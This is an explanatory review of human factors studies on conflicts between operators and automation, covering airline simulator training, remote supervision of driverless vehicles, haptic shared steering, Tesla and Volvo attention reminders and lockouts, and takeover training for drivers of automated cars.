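In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review funded by the FAA, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) found a gap in how researchers assess and measure resilience during unexpected airline events. Accident rates cannot fill this gap because fatal accidents are too rare to show whether a new course has helped. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* puts the recent rate at 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. At that rate, an airline with 500,000 flights a year would expect one about every 14 years.

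Airlines could instead measure the results in the simulator, since crews already return there for training. They could randomly assign crews to varied or standard sessions, then give everyone the same unannounced problem at the next visit, months later. Half the crews could face it during a quiet cruise and half during a busy approach, which would also test whether the training still works when workload is high.

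## Drivers and remote supervisors of automated vehicles

Airline crews train regularly in simulators, but in most places people can buy a partly automated car and use it without training. Preventing conflicts therefore depends more on the vehicle's design. The same is true for people who may one day supervise driverless vehicles from a control room.

### Sending help that the vehicle does not need

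A remote supervisor watches several driverless vehicles on a screen and sends help when one gets stuck. A vehicle waiting at a red light can look much like a stuck one, so the supervisor may intervene even though it would soon have moved off by itself.

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) reports an experiment on this at Coventry University in England. Each of the 24 participants supervised three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles, spending 15 minutes on each number. According to Mechtraveller's *How many autonomous vehicles can one person safely monitor remotely?*, the participants were experienced drivers who had done little monitoring of this kind. The vehicles stopped from time to time, for about 20 seconds on average. If participants thought a vehicle was stuck, they assigned it to another operator, who was imaginary.

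Each vehicle's video had a colored border, a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stopped, and a short message giving the reason. After a vehicle had been stopped for 10 seconds, the border normally turned from green to amber as an alert. During one vehicle's last stop in each run, Bogg and Birrell withheld this alert but kept the timer. Each participant therefore experienced four long stops without the alert, including two designed to prompt an intervention and two that needed none.

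Participants intervened more often without the alert, both when an intervention was expected (p = 0.004) and when it was unnecessary (p = 0.002). Bogg and Birrell had expected participants without the alert to miss more of the vehicles that needed help. The paper plots the intervention rates with and without the alert but does not give the numbers. Over the whole experiment, participants intervened in 92 percent of the events in which the vehicle requested help and in 6 percent of those in which it did not. The 6 percent only roughly indicates how often participants intervened unnecessarily, because some vehicles that made no request were stuck.

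Bogg and Birrell attribute the result to two psychological tendencies: unfinished tasks create tension, and people often prefer doing something to waiting. In their account, the amber border relieved the pressure to act by suggesting that the vehicle was aware of its situation. The experiment measured neither tendency, and the instructions could explain the result more simply. Participants had learned that amber meant a stop that was probably temporary, while green meant that the vehicle was not stopped. When a vehicle stood still for most of a minute with a green border, the border contradicted the vehicle's timer, and a sensible supervisor might suspect a fault.

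The pattern of unnecessary interventions fits this explanation. More than half of them happened while passengers were getting in or out. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and the display did not show the passengers' progress. One participant said that as time passed, they began to doubt that such a stop was deliberate. In general, the longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83). Some participants suggested adding a camera inside the vehicle or sending further messages during the stop.

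The alert also made participants less likely to intervene when they should have, so it is useful only if the vehicle has correctly classified the stop as temporary. Bogg and Birrell recommend that vehicles send a confirmation when nothing is wrong and no message when they are uncertain. But a supervisor watching nine videos could easily overlook a missing message, and a vehicle that misclassified a stop as temporary would still send its confirmation. Explicit requests for help worked 92 percent of the time, which is a good reason to keep them.

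The comparison has other weaknesses. The stops without the alert always came last, when participants may have been tired or may have changed their approach. Intervening also had no downside in the study, whereas a real control room would have few operators to send.

In the main report on the experiment, Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), participants monitored best with five to seven vehicles and could cope with nine for a short time. Those watching only three tended to micromanage and often intervened needlessly, so too little work can also cause conflicts. Neither paper's published summary of results separates the alert's effect by number of vehicles. The results are also of little use for judging the business models described in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, some of which would give one person more than 30 vehicles.

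### Steering against the system

A driver who shares the steering with a machine can come into conflict with it at any moment, whereas remote supervisors decide only now and then whether to intervene. In haptic shared control, a motor applies torque, or turning force, to the steering wheel. The driver feels it and adds their own, and the wheel responds to the sum. Earlier studies cited in *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts* (Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues, 2018) found that such systems increased safety margins and reduced steering activity, but drivers had to apply more torque than when they steered alone.

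Scholtens and colleagues count a conflict whenever the two torques point in opposite directions. Suppose a driver wants to hold the wheel 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) to the left in a curve. The wheel in their simulator had a stiffness of 4.2 newton-meters per radian, so holding it there takes 4.2 × 0.25 = 1.05 newton-meters in total. The driver has to supply whatever the system does not:

| System's torque (newton-meters) | Driver's torque (newton-meters) | Conflict? |
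|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 to the left | No |
| 0.60 to the left | 0.45 to the left | No |
| 0.50 to the right | 1.55 to the left | Yes |
| 1.40 to the left | 0.35 to the right | Yes |

In the third row, the system resists because its planned path is wider than the driver's, and the driver needs about 50% more effort than when steering alone. In the last row, the system plans a sharper turn than the driver, which also counts as a conflict, although the driver needs only a third of the torque required for steering alone. The number of conflicts and the driver's effort are therefore separate measures, and a new design could improve one without improving the other.

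Many haptic shared control systems calculate their torque from a simple model that uses the road a short way ahead and steers the same way for every driver. Boink, van Paassen and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and reducing conflicts between driver and haptic shared control*, adjusted the model's settings to each driver. The system's target wheel angles then matched the driver's better, but the steering torques did not fall by a relevant amount, and differences in timing and lane position remained. Even if the system and the driver steer to the same wheel angle, the system's torque can oppose the driver if it starts turning half a second later.

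Scholtens and colleagues changed the structure of the controller instead. The older design predicted where the car would be 0.7 seconds later and corrected any predicted deviation from the center of the road. The new one followed a path modeled on how people drive and separated two kinds of torque. One corrected deviations from this path, and the other helped the driver through the curve even when there was no deviation. They compare the first to a teacher who corrects every small mistake and the second to one who shows the way.

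Sixteen drivers aged 23 to 28 steered with the old controller, with the new one, and without help in a simulator at a fixed 86 kilometers per hour. With the new controller, conflicts were 2.3 times less frequent than with the old one, and drivers applied 3.2 times less torque. They also applied 2.8 times less torque with the new controller than when steering alone.

The new path modeled the average of all 16 drivers, so the improvement did not come from fitting the system to each person. A closer fit to the average did not guarantee fewer conflicts either. The modeled path had a typical error of 4 centimeters in right-hand curves and 17 in left-hand curves, yet drivers had more conflicts in the right-hand curves. Scholtens and colleagues suggest that the less accurate path happened to let drivers cut the corner as they entered a left-hand curve. If so, supporting the driver's first movement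 into a curve matters more than copying the whole path.

Acceptance did not improve, with drivers rating the new controller, the old one and driving without help about equally useful and satisfying. Air traffic controllers had also rejected some advice that copied their own solutions, so similarity to the user does not guarantee acceptance in either setting.

Drivers also applied less torque partly because the system, by design, supplied more of the torque needed for the curve. A driver who let the system steer would have few conflicts with it, whether they agreed with its steering or were not paying attention, and the experiment had no second task to distinguish the two. Scholtens and colleagues plotted the car's position in the lane but did not test whether lane keeping had improved. They also tested the same people whose driving had shaped the path, and other drivers might agree with it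 less.

Reducing conflicts would still help, because they can cause higher forces, discomfort and even a decline in performance, according to De Jonge, Wildenbeest and colleagues in *The effect of trial-by-trial adaptation on conflicts in haptic shared control*. They studied conflicts in remotely operated equipment, where designers can also change the path that the system supports. Showing drivers the intended path might also help, because a torque conveys only the system's steering command at that moment.

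Some cars let drivers adjust the steering while the automation stays on, and others switch the automation off as soon as the driver steers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared drivers of both kinds in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). Drivers used to systems that switch off were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. This suggests that a system that tolerates small disagreements may keep drivers more involved. But people choose their own cars, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and willingness to steer does not measure how well they would do it.

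### Warnings for drivers who look away

A partly automated car controls its speed and steering, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the automation fails. Rodriguez Paras and Ferris (2023), in *Countermeasures to Detect and Combat Inattention While Driving Partially Automated Systems*, tested warnings of such failures at Texas A&M University. Their 24 participants played a puzzle game on a tablet in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. They also had to count roadside chickens, which showed how well they were watching the road.

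The automation failed six times, twice without warning. A light, sound or vibration warned participants of the other four failures 2 to 3 seconds in advance. For some participants, the warning also indicated whether to take over the steering wheel or the pedals.

Neither the type of warning nor the added information made a reliable difference, but with six versions of the warning and 24 people, the study could only have detected a large one. Participants reacted much later when a failure came without a warning. The researchers report takeover times of 15 to 20 seconds without a warning and less than 5 seconds with one, but they describe this as a trend and do not report a statistical test of it.

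The warning's head start explains only a small part of that gap. Differences between the failures may explain more, because every participant met them in the same order and the same two always came without a warning. In one, steering and pedals failed together near some boxes on the road. In the other, only the pedals failed, on a curve, and a driver may be slow to notice a gradual change in speed. Swapping the failures with and without warnings for half the participants would have separated the effect of the warning from that of the failures.

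The safety results were less encouraging. Seven participants had 13 crashes between them, and the type of warning did not affect the number of crashes. Participants solved 57 percent of the puzzles and reported an average of only 1.6 of the five chickens, again with no reliable difference between warnings. Every participant had to do the puzzles, so the study could not measure how much the added load impaired takeovers. Despite its title, it also did not test the detection of inattention. The warnings depended on the car detecting in advance that its automation would fail.

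### Reminders and lockouts on real roads

Many cars try to keep drivers attentive before anything fails. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's Autopilot monitored their attention only through a sensor that registered turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none, Autopilot displayed a reminder with a flashing blue light. If the driver still did not respond, it added tones, and finally it slowed the car and locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip.

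| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Average time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

Drivers learned to stop the reminders before they escalated. The time they took to put a hand on the wheel did not change, although first-stage reminders became about 0.4 seconds shorter and Mueller and colleagues also write that people learned to respond faster. Drivers took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time they spent looking away from the road rose by 9 percentage points, as did the share they spent on activities such as using a phone.

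In the first week, most reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel but were not turning it. The reminders became more accurate later only because drivers let go of the wheel more often. First-stage reminders also briefly drew drivers' eyes away from the road, mainly to the display. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56 percent of the time during it.

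Like information removal, a lockout takes something away from the operator, but it removes the automation instead of a display. Only four drivers had lockouts, and one of them had 12 of the 16. That driver's lockouts became less frequent, which Mueller and colleagues take as evidence that lockouts deter misuse. This evidence is weak because it comes from one driver and the study had no comparison group without lockouts. Three of the four drivers tried to switch the system back on during a locked-out trip, so they may not have understood what had happened. Lockouts may be fairly common over longer periods. In an earlier survey, described in IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, about 40 percent of people using the two systems with lockouts said theirs had at some point switched off and would not restart.

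Tesla's reminders alone cannot explain the growing distraction. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) followed 29 people who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for four weeks. In the second half of the month, these drivers were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Two of the study's three groups became less attentive over the month, while the third was inattentive from the start. Drivers apparently relax as they get used to partial automation, and the reminders limit how long they look away or take their hands off the wheel each time.

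In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, IIHS president David Harkey attributes the problem to what drivers learn from the system, and warns against teaching them that paying attention means nudging the wheel. Nudging the wheel would be less effective against a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, though people can look at the road without taking it in. Drivers seem willing to accept such monitoring. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* reports that 87 percent of nearly 3,500 owners kept the system on every time or most times they drove.

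Another approach is to ask drivers about the road. NC State's *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (2025) describes a system that beeps and displays a question about the surroundings. Unlike a nudge of the wheel, a correct answer requires the driver to have looked. But the question is also another message for the driver to read.

Neither of the month-long studies measured how well drivers took over from the automation when necessary. Crash records do not yet show whether cars with stricter reminders crash less often. IIHS found that partial automation in BMW and Nissan vehicles offered no safety benefit beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking, but that comparison covers the automation as a whole rather than the effect of stricter reminders.

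### Teaching drivers to take over

Drivers might handle the automation better if they knew its limits. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, tested this in two experiments with 60 drivers each. The first compared basic lessons, lessons that also covered problems such as overtrust, and lessons with feedback on a knowledge test. The second compared video training with training in a real car, and demonstrations with practice. After the training, all the drivers drove in a simulator under conditions that make driver assistance unreliable, such as fog or faded lane markings.

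All types of training improved knowledge, with feedback and training in a real car helping most. But no type reliably improved decisions about when to switch the assistance off. Some groups reacted faster or steered better in particular comparisons, without a consistent pattern.

Every group received some training before the driving test, so this result does not show that training is useless for decisions. In the first experiment, the assistance also kept working perfectly in the fog and on the faded markings, so drivers who left it on saw nothing go wrong and had little reason to change their minds. The drivers also knew their task was to recognize the system's limits, so the test did not show what they would do when distracted.

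In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested takeovers by distracted drivers. They simulated a more advanced kind of automation, which lets drivers do other things until the car requests a takeover. The 48 participants had held a license for less than a year. One group received only basic instructions, and a second also had lessons on the system's limits, distraction and the driver's legal responsibility. A third had the same lessons and then practiced takeovers four times with feedback.

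During the test, participants did either arithmetic at their own pace or a memory task at a pace set by the computer. The car then gave them 6 or 10 seconds to take over before a construction zone or a patch of thick fog. Both groups that had lessons took over a little more than 0.8 seconds sooner than the group with basic instructions. Adding practice to the lessons did not make drivers faster. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by DeGuzman and Donmez in which drivers taught about their responsibility also took over faster than drivers taught about the system's limits.

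Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, treat reaction time and takeover quality as separate measures because a fast takeover is not necessarily a good one. In the training trial, drivers who had practiced stayed an average of 11 centimeters closer to the center of the lane than those given basic instructions, and rated their workload lower. Training had no reliable effect on how hard drivers braked.

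The drivers who had practiced also paid less attention to their other task. Before the takeover request, they spent 23 percentage points less of their time looking at it than the group with basic instructions, and 13 points more looking at the road ahead. They completed fewer arithmetic problems than either of the other groups. Some of their advantage may therefore come from being less distracted when the request arrived, rather than from switching tasks better. That habit would be safe, but it would give drivers less of the freedom this kind of automation is supposed to offer.

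The extra practice also gave the trained drivers more experience with the simulator's steering, which could explain why they kept closer to the center of the lane. Wang and colleagues tested everyone soon after training, so their results don't show whether the effects last for months. Giving the comparison group the same amount of ordinary driving in the simulator would separate takeover skill from familiarity with the controls. Paying all participants for correct answers in the other task would show whether practice still helps drivers who have a reason to stay absorbed in that task.
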